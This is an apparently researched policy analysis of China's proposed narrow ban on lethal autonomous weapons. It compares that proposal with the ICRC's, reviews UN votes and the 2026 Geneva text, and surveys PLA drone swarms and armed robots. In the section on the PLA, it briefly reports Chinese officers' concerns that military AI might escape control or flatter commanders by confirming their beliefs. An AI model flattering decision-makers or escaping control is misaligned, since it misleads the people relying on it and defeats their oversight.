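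The test for evolution is also hard to apply before a war. Engineers can truthfully report that any new ability they expect falls within expectations, and they cannot report one they do not expect. China seems to recognize that the term needs work, since it called for more specific criteria on both autonomy and evolution.

| Characteristic | A: abort link | B: no link | C: no link, learns in the field |
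|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control during the whole task | No | Yes | Yes |
| No way to terminate | No | Yes, unless a timer counts | Yes, unless a timer counts |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | Only if it learns to attack almost anything |
| Evolution beyond expectations | No | No | Possibly |
| **China's ban, if all five are needed** | Not banned | Not banned | Banned only after it has gone badly wrong |
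| **ICRC's proposals** | Allowed within limits | Allowed only if other safeguards replace the link | Probably banned |

### Where the Red Cross draws the line

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon much more broadly, as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has activated it. All three versions of the drone fit this definition.

The ICRC has urged states since 2015 to agree on limits on autonomous weapons, and in May 2021 it recommended two prohibitions. One would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other would cover autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal within binding limits. These limits could confine the weapons to targets that are military by nature, restrict how long and how widely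 they operate, keep them away from civilians, and require a person to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

Neither prohibition would cover Version A, because a military radar is an object and the drone's behaviour is fairly predictable. The drone would still have to respect the limits. On land, an area twenty kilometres across is rarely free of civilians, so the army might have to shrink the area or use the drone at sea.

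Version B is a borderline case. Neither of the two prohibitions clearly covers it. The problem is the requirement for supervision and deactivation, though the ICRC now mentions self-destruction or self-neutralisation, "where necessary", as another safeguard. A reliable timer might therefore make version B acceptable to the ICRC if the army also kept the flight short and the area empty. For this version, the Chinese and ICRC proposals differ mainly over whether any international rule governs how an army uses the drone, and less over whether the drone may exist.

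Version C of the drone would probably fall under the ban on unpredictable weapons, even if it had not yet attacked an airport. The ICRC argues that if a weapon's functioning can change after an attack has begun, its user cannot reliably direct it or limit its effects.

China's position differs most from the ICRC's if the army keeps version A, with its abort link, but has the drone search for and attack human figures. The ICRC would ban this drone outright, partly because a person's legal status can change within seconds, when a soldier surrenders or is wounded, and a stored target profile does not reliably show this. China would not ban it. Its paper suggests that states should "distinguish" weapons against people from weapons against equipment, but proposes no rule based on the distinction.

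On the cumulative reading, China's ban would extend existing law very little, if at all. Customary humanitarian law already prohibits weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective. A device that kills regardless of its target is such a weapon, whatever its other features, so armies already may not lawfully use any weapon in China's banned category. A treaty could still make the rule more precise and harder to deny, which is one reason the ICRC wants its own proposals written down.

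### Why armies would not want the banned weapon

A weapon with all five characteristics would be a burden to the army that owned it. A commander could not recall it when a ceasefire began. It would attack his own troops if they entered the area, because it does not distinguish between targets. He could not plan around it, because its abilities would change in unforeseen ways. A government might keep such a weapon as a threat or use it for terror, but would have trouble using it in battle.

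Each characteristic can still describe real weapons. The ICRC treats landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and an ordinary anti-personnel mine has four of the five characteristics. It can kill, nobody controls it after soldiers have laid it, nobody can switch it off short of clearing it by hand, and it explodes under whoever steps on it. Armies have laid millions of these mines. China reports that it has given demining support to more than forty countries since 1998, so it has experience with the harm left by weapons that nobody can turn off.

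Armies accept these faults because a mine is cheap and stays where soldiers put it. It falls outside China's proposed category because it does not learn. A future machine that shared the mine's four faults but could move would also fall outside the category if it did not learn. Of the five conditions, evolution therefore narrows the ban the most. If China dropped it, the ban would still be narrow and would still overlap with existing law, but it would begin to cover weapons that armies have actually wanted.

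### The case for a narrow ban

In its 2022 paper, China argues for keeping the ban narrow on the grounds that broader discussions are harder to conclude and that general prohibitions could damage legitimate defence and the peaceful use of technology.

The diplomatic argument is that a weapons protocol must be adopted by consensus, so it needs the agreement of the states that have the weapons, and they are unlikely to give up something they already use. The other major powers rejected a ban in 2018, which lends this some support. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023) compares the texts that governments put forward in the following years. A March 2022 paper from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea combined existing legal requirements with non-binding principles and good practices. China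 was at least proposing a new legal prohibition, though a small one.

China's offer of a narrow ban has not brought the other major powers closer to a treaty. China first published its five characteristics in 2018, yet the United States and Russia still voted in November 2025 against a UN resolution that urged states to complete the elements of an instrument, according to Mako's article for the Lieber Institute. If their concern is giving up useful weapons, China's definition should have met it long ago. They may instead object to any treaty, in which case a narrow definition gains nothing. Defenders of the definition can reply that a small treaty is worth having because states can build on it later, as they did when they moved from restricting landmines to banning anti-personnel mines. But that ban took a separate treaty, which the three biggest military powers have not joined.

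China's preferred precedent is the protocol on blinding lasers, which it has cited since 2016. The ICRC counts that protocol among the most effective examples of humanitarian disarmament because states banned the weapons before they were in wide use. However, the comparison makes China's proposal look more demanding than it is. When states agreed on the laser ban in 1995, several armed forces gave up practical weapons that they had been developing and might have used. A ban on weapons with all five characteristics would not require armed forces to give up anything similar.

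A treaty can restrict what an autonomous weapon does without restricting its parts. The argument from dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, is right that restricting the parts could do real economic harm, because the same cameras, chips and navigation software go into delivery drones and cars. But the ICRC's definition covers only selecting targets and applying force to them, neither of which a delivery drone does, and it expressly leaves out autonomous navigation. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots suggested the same approach in 2018 to protect civilian uses of autonomy.

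The argument is also hard to reconcile with the limit Chinese diplomats set in 2018, that the ban would cover only use. Such a ban would leave civilian research untouched even if it applied to every autonomous weapon. Concern for peaceful technology might justify either a narrow definition or a ban limited to use, but it cannot easily justify both.

China's position is stronger on defensive weapons. Ships carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a human operator may be too slow, and a blanket ban on autonomous weapons would prohibit these guns. China instead proposes to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. Few would object to this, and the ICRC's proposals have the same structure. But China wants countries to "decide on their own specific measures" for regulation according to their national situation, while the ICRC wants limits that bind every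 country. Almost every autonomous weapon that an army might want falls into the category China would regulate, so states would have very few obligations to each other over these weapons.

### What a ban on use leaves legal

It is uncertain whether China still wants to ban only use, because Bode and her colleagues cite a 2021 Chinese statement against development. In its 2022 paper, China suggests that states "prohibit such weapons systems", without mentioning use or development, and asks countries only for self-restraint in research. It again cites the blinding laser protocol, which prohibits using and transferring the lasers but not developing or producing them.

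If the 2018 limit still applies, a state could join the treaty and keep designing, testing, manufacturing and storing the forbidden weapons. It could also sell them, unless the treaty copied the laser protocol's ban on transfers. A group of mostly Latin American countries submitted a much stricter draft protocol in 2022, which sixteen delegations supported by May 2024. It would prohibit the design, development, production, possession, transfer and use of autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control.

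A ban on use removes some of the reason for building a weapon, and inspectors would struggle to enforce a ban on development when the decisive part is software. But a ban on use alone lets countries keep the weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession, and several countries kept large stocks for decades, partly in case an enemy broke the rule. The later Chemical Weapons Convention, which is backed by inspections, required them to destroy those stocks.

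A country can breach a ban on use only in war, when outsiders have the least access. Doctors could recognise injuries from a blinding laser, but a crater does not show whether an operator approved the strike.

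## How China has voted and negotiated on autonomous weapons

China has called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons since 2018. Its votes in New York and its conduct in the Geneva talks give some idea of how hard it has worked for one.

### What China wants agreed first

*Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains the October 2025 wording of China's condition for a treaty. It uses "mature" where other translations use "ripe". China wanted consensus first on the "working characterisations" of the weapons and on the "scope of the regulation".

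China named no date and did not say how complete the agreement must be, but its condition is specific enough to test. If states agree on a description and a scope and China still says the time is not ripe, the condition was an excuse.

A month later, in a working paper for the convention's annual meeting, China (2025) did not repeat its support for a binding instrument. It asked the expert group to continue its discussions and make "substantive progress as soon as possible", and it wanted a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns. The paper is short and deals largely with landmines, so the omission is weak evidence of a retreat.

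### The votes in New York

The General Assembly votes twice on each of these resolutions. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, votes in October or November, and the full Assembly usually follows in December. The resolutions are not legally binding. A dash in the table means that a figure or national vote is unconfirmed.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining | China | United States | Russia |
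|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Abstained | For | Against |
| General Assembly, 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Abstained | For | Against |
| First Committee, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | – | – | – |
| General Assembly, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | – | – | – |
| First Committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Abstained | Against | Against |
| General Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | – | – | – |
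| First Committee, 2026 | 163 | – | – | – | – | – |

The national votes for 2025 are in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), and the Assembly's total for that year is in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Podar's *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (2024) compares the Assembly's two earlier totals. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against these weapons, reported the other committee results, including in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

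The United States voted for these resolutions in 2023 but against them in 2025. Russia voted against them in both years, and China abstained in both. By 2025 China was therefore the least opposed of the three, though its vote had not changed.

The 2025 resolution made few demands. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), it called on the parties to the weapons convention to work towards completing the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiation". It set no deadline, left the drafting in Geneva, where China wants it, and did not require new talks in New York. The campaigners were disappointed. A government that favours a treaty once states have agreed on the basics could have voted for the resolution without contradicting itself.

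China may still have objected to some of the text. The resolution noted the UN Secretary-General's calls to start negotiating a binding instrument, which China considered premature, and it encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" without specifying a forum. Shortly before the vote, China had told the same committee that the weapons convention was the most appropriate forum. But that statement was not an explanation of its vote, and China's reasons for abstaining remain unconfirmed.

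Britain, France, India and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons and large armed forces, all voted for the resolution, so military power alone does not explain China's abstention. The other abstainers included Iran, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Poland.

It would be especially useful to know how China voted in October 2026, because states had by then agreed on a description of the weapons. A vote in favour, rather than another abstention, would suggest that the agreement had changed something for Beijing. The rise in the total from 156 to 163 does not show how China voted, since any seven countries could account for it.

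### Military AI more broadly

China has been more willing to support general talks on military AI, a field that mostly does not involve selecting targets. In December 2021 it brought a position paper on the subject to the weapons convention's previous review conference. Li Song, its disarmament ambassador, told the state news agency Xinhua that this was China's first proposal for regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the convention. The paper covered research, deployment and use, so it was broader than a ban on using one type of weapon.

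The passages Xinhua quoted call for consensus through dialogue and for "an effective governance regime", but they don't name any system that armies should give up. The South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* also quotes Li as opposing the use of AI "to seek absolute military superiority". It would be hard to show that anyone had broken such a rule, because every army would like to be superior but few would describe their aim as absolute superiority. The phrase fits China's worry about American power better than it fits any particular restriction on China.

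The votes on a separate resolution about military AI in November 2025 give firmer evidence. The committee adopted it by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. China voted for the full resolution and for all seven operative paragraphs that were put to separate votes. The United States and Russia voted against the full resolution. The United States also opposed six of the seven paragraphs, and Russia supported none of them.

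The resolution set up a three-day meeting in 2026 for states to exchange views and consider next steps. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024 but now saw a risk of "creating a global governance" regime. China accepted that risk. The meeting would not restrict the PLA or the American armed forces, but Washington still voted no.

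China has been less accommodating at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea launched outside the UN. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, China and the United States both endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul the next year, around sixty countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China declined. In 2026 both countries declined to join the declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. None of these texts was legally binding.

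Geopolitechs relays an explanation of the two refusals in 2026 from a commentator named Jin. Jin says the United States wanted to preserve its ambiguity on autonomous weapons and avoid transparency, while China had doubts about vague principles such as "responsible use". Each explanation could easily apply to the other country. Kania accused China in 2018 of cultivating ambiguity, and American diplomats also object to loose drafting. If refusing a voluntary declaration shows that a government wants a free hand, then both governments want one.

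China's preference for the UN may explain part of the contrast. Its October 2025 statement called the UN the "main channel" for arms control and stressed the equal right of all countries to take part, whereas a few governments organise the REAIM summits. But China had endorsed the first REAIM text, so it was not refusing on principle to sign texts from outside the UN. The later texts were more detailed, and either their contents or worsening relations with the West could have deterred China.

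### The text agreed in September 2026

The Geneva expert group met formally for thirty days between 2024 and 2026 to work on elements of an instrument. On the last evening, 4 September 2026, the chair stopped the clock so that delegates could finish within their mandate. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), which carried an Agence France-Presse report, said that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text and dated the agreement to the next day, Saturday.

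The chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to delegates the following week. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described the weapons it covers, the prohibitions and regulations that follow from humanitarian law, and a requirement of "control and human judgment". The text also contains measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and provisions on responsibility.

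Paragraph 25, which describes the weapons, matters most for judging China's position. The draft discussed on 31 August, as South Africa read it out, covered weapons and components "that can identify, select and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the United States proposed adding "with lethal force", and Russia wanted the paragraph to refer to "causing death to a person". Russia argued that the group's mandate did not cover machines that damage only infrastructure. France, which spoke before both, opposed defining lethality because humanitarian law contains no such definition, and it understood the description to include weapons that destroy objects.

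Delegates also argued about how specific a human choice had to be to exclude a weapon from the description. The draft excluded a system if the people planning or carrying out the attack chose "the specific target or specific group of targets". Pakistan warned that this exclusion could make the description meaningless, because soldiers usually define groups by their characteristics. An army might send out a machine to find and destroy "enemy tanks" and claim that a human had chosen the targets because enemy tanks were a specific group.

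In den Bosch closed most of that gap on the final day. According to the UN transcript, he stated for the record that a specific group means something like a particular formation that soldiers have identified. He said a whole class of targets does not count if the machine chooses which members to attack. He also recorded that the description depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. The negotiating group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them.

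The radar-hunting drone with an abort link would probably fall within paragraph 25, because its crew chose the type of radar but the drone chooses which individual radar to attack. China's proposed ban would not cover it.

Neither the August draft nor the chair's account of paragraph 25 adopts China's 2018 definition, which would require a weapon to be impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve. But this does not mean China lost the argument over definitions. Since 2022 it has applied its five characteristics only to the weapons it would ban, so it can accept a wide description of autonomous weapons and still argue for a narrow prohibition.

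The prohibitions are therefore more informative. Nigeria, which attended as an observer, summarised the June draft as prohibiting weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, whose effects people cannot sufficiently anticipate and limit, or that cannot otherwise comply with humanitarian law. The first two resemble China's fourth and fifth characteristics, but either was enough for a ban under the draft, whereas China would ban only a weapon that had both and met three other conditions. The draft also listed timely deactivation as a safeguard for weapons that remained legal, whereas China treats the impossibility of termination as one of the conditions for a ban.

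How much of the June wording survived is unconfirmed. After the adoption, Austria complained that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. China was on the speakers' list for paragraph 25 on 31 August, but what it asked to change is also unconfirmed, so it would be unfair to blame China for weakening the text or to credit it with protecting the text.

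China accepted the report, and its delegate told the preparatory meeting that "China welcomes the consensus adoption" of it. This was a concession of a sort, since the agreed description of autonomous weapons was broader than the one China had proposed in 2018. But it created no obligation. The text explicitly left open the nature of any instrument, and Turkey joined the consensus while stating that the work should not become a step towards a binding one.

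China was also not among the 39 parties that joined Brazil's statement on 31 August, which called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than seventy states had backed negotiations based on the group's text. France, Germany and Pakistan joined Brazil's statement, so the draft's supporters included countries with sizeable armies.

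The agreement largely satisfied China's first condition for negotiating, a common working description. Whether it satisfied the second condition is less clear. The group had agreed on some prohibitions and regulations, but paragraph 25 left room to include or exclude particular weapons later, so a cautious government could say that the scope was still open. China needed to explain which parts remained unsettled, but its short statement to the preparatory meeting did not.

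### The review conference in November 2026

Two months before the review conference, Russia and China spoke about what should follow the September text. Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or prohibitions and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. China supported the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" under the convention and hoped the conference would agree on "a mutually acceptable mandate". China sounded more open to new rules than Russia did, but its statement mentioned neither a treaty nor a date.

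Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They got only the mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) draws on the Guardian's report to describe the countries' positions. Diplomats accused Russia of filibustering from the opening day but thought the American delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept. The United States remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty, though it said human control had come up between Xi and President Trump that week. China and Iran, along with European and NATO states, had expressed "support or willingness for a new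 protocol".

Supporting a protocol is different from being willing to accept one, and the phrase "support or willingness" leaves unclear which applied to China. The summary also lists France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding result, although both are European members of NATO. They may have wanted a protocol eventually but opposed a commitment at that point, or their delegations may have taken different positions on different days. Either would make "support or willingness" a loose description.

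No statement by China at the conference has confirmed the claim. China had said for years that it would negotiate once conditions were right, which is consistent with the weaker part of the claim, that it was willing to negotiate. Active support for starting treaty negotiations in November 2026 would have been a real change, because it would have meant that China now considered the conditions right. A newspaper's summary of many delegations' positions is not enough to establish that change.

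China's record at this conference looks better than Russia's in the reports, which describe Russia's objections in detail and do not name China among those who blocked the mandate. It is harder to say whether China did better than the United States. American delegates opposed a binding result but seem to have worked for some agreement. China reportedly had no objection to a protocol, but there is no public record that it pressed for one.

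The final mandate also met China's September request for a next step that every party could accept. A delegation that wanted binding negotiations would have seen this outcome as a defeat, as the campaigners did.

### What the position has cost China

Supporting a treaty has drawbacks for a government when it means giving up a useful weapon, quarrelling with a partner or taking the blame for a failure. From 2018 to November 2026, China is not known to have had to give up a weapon or cast the deciding objection in the talks on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia had already rejected a ban when China proposed one. In 2026 Russia announced its opposition to new rules well before the final conference, so any delegation could say it was willing to negotiate without expecting to have to.

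China's conduct in Geneva is weak evidence of whether it sincerely wanted a treaty. Because Russia blocked one, China could have behaved the same way whether or not its support was sincere.

China's record at the UN General Assembly in New York is more revealing because no state has a veto there. China could have voted for the 2025 resolution with almost no consequence, as Britain and France did, but it abstained. Anyone who says China supports a treaty has to explain that abstention. The best explanation available is that China wanted agreement on definitions first, as it had said openly, but the resolution called on states to complete the text that contained the definition.

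China has sometimes disagreed with Russia, a close partner. It voted for the 2025 resolution on military AI while Russia voted against it, and it told the preparatory meeting that it favoured developing new rules just after Russia had argued that none were needed. These disagreements did China little diplomatic harm. Its public statements show no sign that it criticised Russia for obstructing the talks, which would have done it more harm.

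China's choice of forum also limits what it risks by supporting a treaty. As long as negotiations must take place within the weapons convention, any treaty needs Russian and American consent. Supporters of a ban could instead negotiate among themselves, as supporters of a landmine ban did. But Britain, Canada and Sweden also defended the convention in 2026, and a treaty without the main military powers would leave most of the relevant weapons untouched. China in particular has little reason to accept limits that do not bind the United States.

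China could face a harder choice if Russia and the United States soften their objections before the new mandate ends in 2028. It would have to say whether the September description is good enough, which weapons it wants to prohibit and whether it would accept a ban that covered something the PLA might use. Even if they do not, another First Committee resolution calling for negotiations would let China support a treaty in a vote that Russia cannot block.

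## What the Chinese military has built while supporting a ban

On 13 April 2018, Chinese diplomats in Geneva called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. The same day, the Chinese air force published details of its contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania writes that the contest would also explore new ways of fighting with swarms. The proposed ban did not cover development, and the timing may have been a coincidence. What the PLA has built and bought since then is better evidence than these two announcements.

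### "Intelligentized" warfare and the person in command

Chinese strategists divide the modernization of their armed forces into three stages. Mechanization supplies modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, "informatization" connects them through data networks, and "intelligentization" adds AI and robots. *China's War Wolves*, a memo by Singleton, Burnham and colleagues (2026) from a hawkish Washington think tank, quotes Xi's instruction to the 2022 Party congress to speed up "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* relays the American assessment that China was still developing both the concepts and the equipment for the last stage.

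PLA writers generally say a person should stay in charge of AI. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from the PLA Daily, the newspaper of the commission that runs the armed forces. The number of articles stating that a human commander has the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, mostly because the newspaper published more about AI. Its articles on the subject rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period. The share insisting on human authority grew only from about 5% to 6%, but it did not fall as the newspaper became more enthusiastic about AI.

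The principle allows machines considerable freedom. Chinese and Western writers use the same three terms. A person "in the loop" approves each attack, a person "on the loop" supervises and can intervene, and a person "out of the loop" does neither. In the articles Lim read, commanders delegate limited autonomy and keep the power to intervene. A commander can therefore keep final authority over an operation in which machines pick the individual targets. Kania noticed in 2018 that the PLA seemed less uneasy than others about having people only supervise.

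Singleton and colleagues sum up the doctrine with a phrase from a PLA publication, "human-set intent, machine-executed operations". But the article they cite is about foreign armed forces, so the phrase may describe what Chinese officers think their rivals are doing.

Some Chinese writers expect the human role to shrink. Takagi's *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) surveyed about 370 PLA Daily articles on military theory from 2023, 132 of which discussed military AI. Some writers looked forward to AI that would direct unmanned weapons by itself and rapidly upgrade itself. Others feared that such a system would escape control and kill innocent people, and wanted to keep a human in the loop. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) describes human soldiers as the ultimate decision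 makers, but also predicts "flash wars" so fast that autonomous fighting between machines "might be the only way out".

### Drone swarms

Drone swarms are the programme with the most public evidence. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that in March 2026 state television broadcast the first full demonstration of Atlas, a system with one vehicle to launch the drones, another for command and a third for support. China is also working on launching swarms from the air. According to FlightGlobal, the state aircraft maker AVIC presented the Jetank, a large drone meant to release dozens of small ones, at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, though the display did not establish how well it works.

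The boldest claims come from China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned arms maker. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) reports the company's claim that one person can control a swarm of 96 drones. In a state television video, CETC engineers said the drones can finish a mission with no signal and "operate entirely on their own without human controls". They did not say what kind of mission. Their statements could describe drones that fly in formation and photograph an area without a signal, or drones that decide whom to attack, which is much harder.

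CETC was more restrained in a September 2026 article that Liang summarises. It claimed that Chinese swarms can regroup after losses or jamming, pick out targets together and divide tasks among themselves. It admitted that they still struggle to recognise small targets in cluttered surroundings, and that engineers are still developing tactics against an opponent who adapts. In 2025, an American air force think tank judged that neither swarm tactics nor the pairing of drones with crewed weapons was yet "fully realized" in China. It thought swarm tactics were probably the more mature of the two, and the more likely to appear in a near-term conflict (Washington Times, 2025).

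PLA purchasing records confirm its interest in swarms, but not that the swarms would be autonomous. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over more than 200 miles. Most of the requests about targeting concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets, and so do not show whether a person or a machine would decide to fire. The records include no secret programmes or requests for major weapons, and the study largely left robots and autonomous vehicles for later work, so the findings do not rule out PLA purchases of autonomous weapons. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* cites research by PLA-linked scientists on lethal swarms that would fight in cities, possibly in Taiwan, with minimal human oversight.

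If CETC's claims are true and the swarm is armed, it would have up to three of the five characteristics in China's definition. It would be lethal, it could attack without human intervention after launch, and nobody could stop it once the signal was lost unless the engineers had built in a timer or a command to return. China's proposed ban would not apply, because the swarm would lack the other two characteristics. It would not kill indiscriminately, since CETC advertises its ability to screen targets, and it would not evolve beyond human expectations.

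CETC lists "autonomous learning and evolution" among five abilities that an effective swarm needs, and calls fully autonomous evolution during operations the next frontier. Chinese diplomats treat evolution as one characteristic of a weapon that states should prohibit. They use the word somewhat differently, to mean gaining abilities that exceed what people expected, whereas CETC's engineers presumably want improvements they have planned. But a machine that rewrites its own tactics in battle could easily develop abilities that its engineers didn't expect.

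### Uncrewed combat aircraft

At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed ground, air and underwater drones, along with combat aircraft intended to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. China also has a stealthy combat drone, the GJ-11. FlightGlobal notes that outsiders know little about it.

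A parade can prove that an airframe exists but not that the aircraft is autonomous, because autonomy depends on the software. Combat footage has the same limitation. China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026), an official video from August, shows army drones scouting and striking an uncrewed boat. Its caption does not describe the drones as autonomous, and viewers can't tell whether an operator approved the strike.

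The publicly known plans keep a pilot involved. The Pentagon's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) says that two Chinese companies flew prototypes of a new generation of fighters in December 2024. The Pentagon expects these fighters to guide uncrewed aircraft in combat and to enter service by 2035. A drone that takes orders from a nearby pilot is under human control for at least part of its task, so it does not meet the autonomy criterion in China's definition. If jamming cut the link and the drone went on attacking, it would be in much the same position as CETC's swarm. It is unconfirmed whether Chinese engineers have programmed the drones to carry on, circle or go home if they lose the link.

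### Armed robot dogs

The PLA is testing four-legged robots for scouting ahead of infantry, clearing obstacles and carrying supplies. Singleton and colleagues report that the Chinese company Unitree sells a small model commercially and that versions carrying rifles have appeared in PLA exercises. Military institutions and the paramilitary police have also sought robot-dog support services through public tenders.

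Most of this evidence concerns robots' ability to move on their own. A robot that can find its way up a staircase may still need a soldier to aim and fire. Singleton and colleagues identified what looked like laser sensors on vehicles in the 2025 parade. Such sensors can help with targeting, but they are equally useful for avoiding obstacles. Singleton and colleagues see the robots as the clearest sign that the military is turning its doctrine into equipment. That is reasonable for robots in general, but it is weaker support for claims about robots that decide to shoot.

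An armed robot dog fired by a soldier has only one of the five characteristics, lethality. If it chose its own targets, it would also have autonomy, but the ban still wouldn't cover it as long as someone could switch it off. American engineers are also making armed robots more autonomous. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes an experiment in which four ground vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats. The United States has not proposed a ban, so this work is easier to reconcile with its diplomacy.

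### Drones for sale

In 2019 the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, accused Chinese manufacturers of selling drones they advertised as fully autonomous, including in lethal strikes. Manufacturers still advertise this way. Hosford cites a fairly small company, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, whose module offers "autonomous target recognition" for a small attack drone. He doubts the module has much of a civilian market and thinks the company is probably hoping for PLA contracts.

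Recognising a target is only part of choosing one. With some attack drones, an operator marks a vehicle on a screen and the drone steers itself the rest of the way, so jamming in the last few hundred metres does not stop it. A seller could honestly call that drone autonomous even though a person picked the target. Even if the module and the drones Esper mentioned can find and hit targets without human help, that would not be enough to meet China's definition.

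No one has confirmed whether any foreign buyer has received a Chinese drone that selects and attacks targets by itself. Such a sale would be hard to reconcile with the hope that China would restrain the spread of these weapons, but China has not promised to stop selling them. The buyer could also change the software after delivery, which would make it hard to tell whether the seller or the buyer had decided to make the drone autonomous.

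### Does the PLA want human control for its own reasons?

The PLA is the Communist Party's army, and the Party supervises it from within its units. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) explains that a Party committee oversees a unit's major decisions and that its commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. A weapon that started a fight by itself would bypass the committee, the commander and the commissar.

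The PLA Daily rarely makes this political argument. Lim found that operational language outnumbered talk of Party control by well over 20 to 1 in its articles on commanders and AI. Its writers usually argue that somebody has to bear responsibility for war and a machine cannot. As Lim points out, officers who write this way may also be defending their own standing, and we cannot tell from an official newspaper what they privately believe. But the articles are written in Chinese for a military audience, so they are probably not meant mainly to impress diplomats in Geneva.

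Chinese officers also have practical doubts about the technology, which give the military a reason to be careful even without a treaty. The articles Takagi surveyed mention biased training data, enemy deception, accidental first strikes and wars that escalate faster than politicians can react. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) quotes a PLA Daily article arguing that AI should work by "enhancing rather than replacing human agency". The South China Morning Post reported that another article warned that AI might flatter commanders by confirming what they already believed.

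The Chinese military also has strong reasons to loosen control. DroneXL reports that the PLA Daily ran at least four articles between July and November 2026 on giving frontline commanders more freedom. An October article said troops in recent wars had missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level", but that major operations should stay under central command. In November, two air force researchers wrote that Ukrainian units may strike without asking again if they were given authority beforehand and the target is inside their assigned area.

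These articles are about people, and an army that hesitates to let a captain fire without permission will probably be more reluctant to let a drone do so. But an army would use an autonomous munition in the same way, assigning it an area and authorizing it in advance to fire. If the PLA becomes comfortable giving its soldiers that authority, extending it to machines would be a smaller step than it is now.

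The Party's distrust of its officers could also lead it to rely more on machines. In January 2026 the government announced investigations of two of the PLA's most senior generals, which left the commission that runs the armed forces with two of its seven members. Lim interprets the purges and the turn to AI as related, with Xi hoping that machines can make up for commanders he does not trust. Probasco and colleagues likewise find that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a remedy for weaknesses in its officer corps. Software that advises a general is not an autonomous weapon, and it might even tighten central control. But the Party's desire for control does not necessarily protect the judgement of officers in the field.

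The PLA's own interests therefore give some assurance that people will decide when to start an operation and what it is for, but much less assurance that a person will approve each strike, especially once jamming makes approval impractical.

### What is known about legal reviews

China joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions in 1983. Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. For an autonomous drone, reviewers would need to know how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, what it does after losing its signal and whether it learns in the field. If it does, tests done before delivery may be a poor guide to its behaviour a few weeks later.

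The Protocol does not require states to publish their reviews, and China has published very little. Outsiders do not know whether lawyers have reviewed the swarms described above, who would have the power to stop a programme, or whether any Chinese weapon has ever failed a review. China may be carrying out the reviews, but outsiders cannot count them as a safeguard while so little is published.

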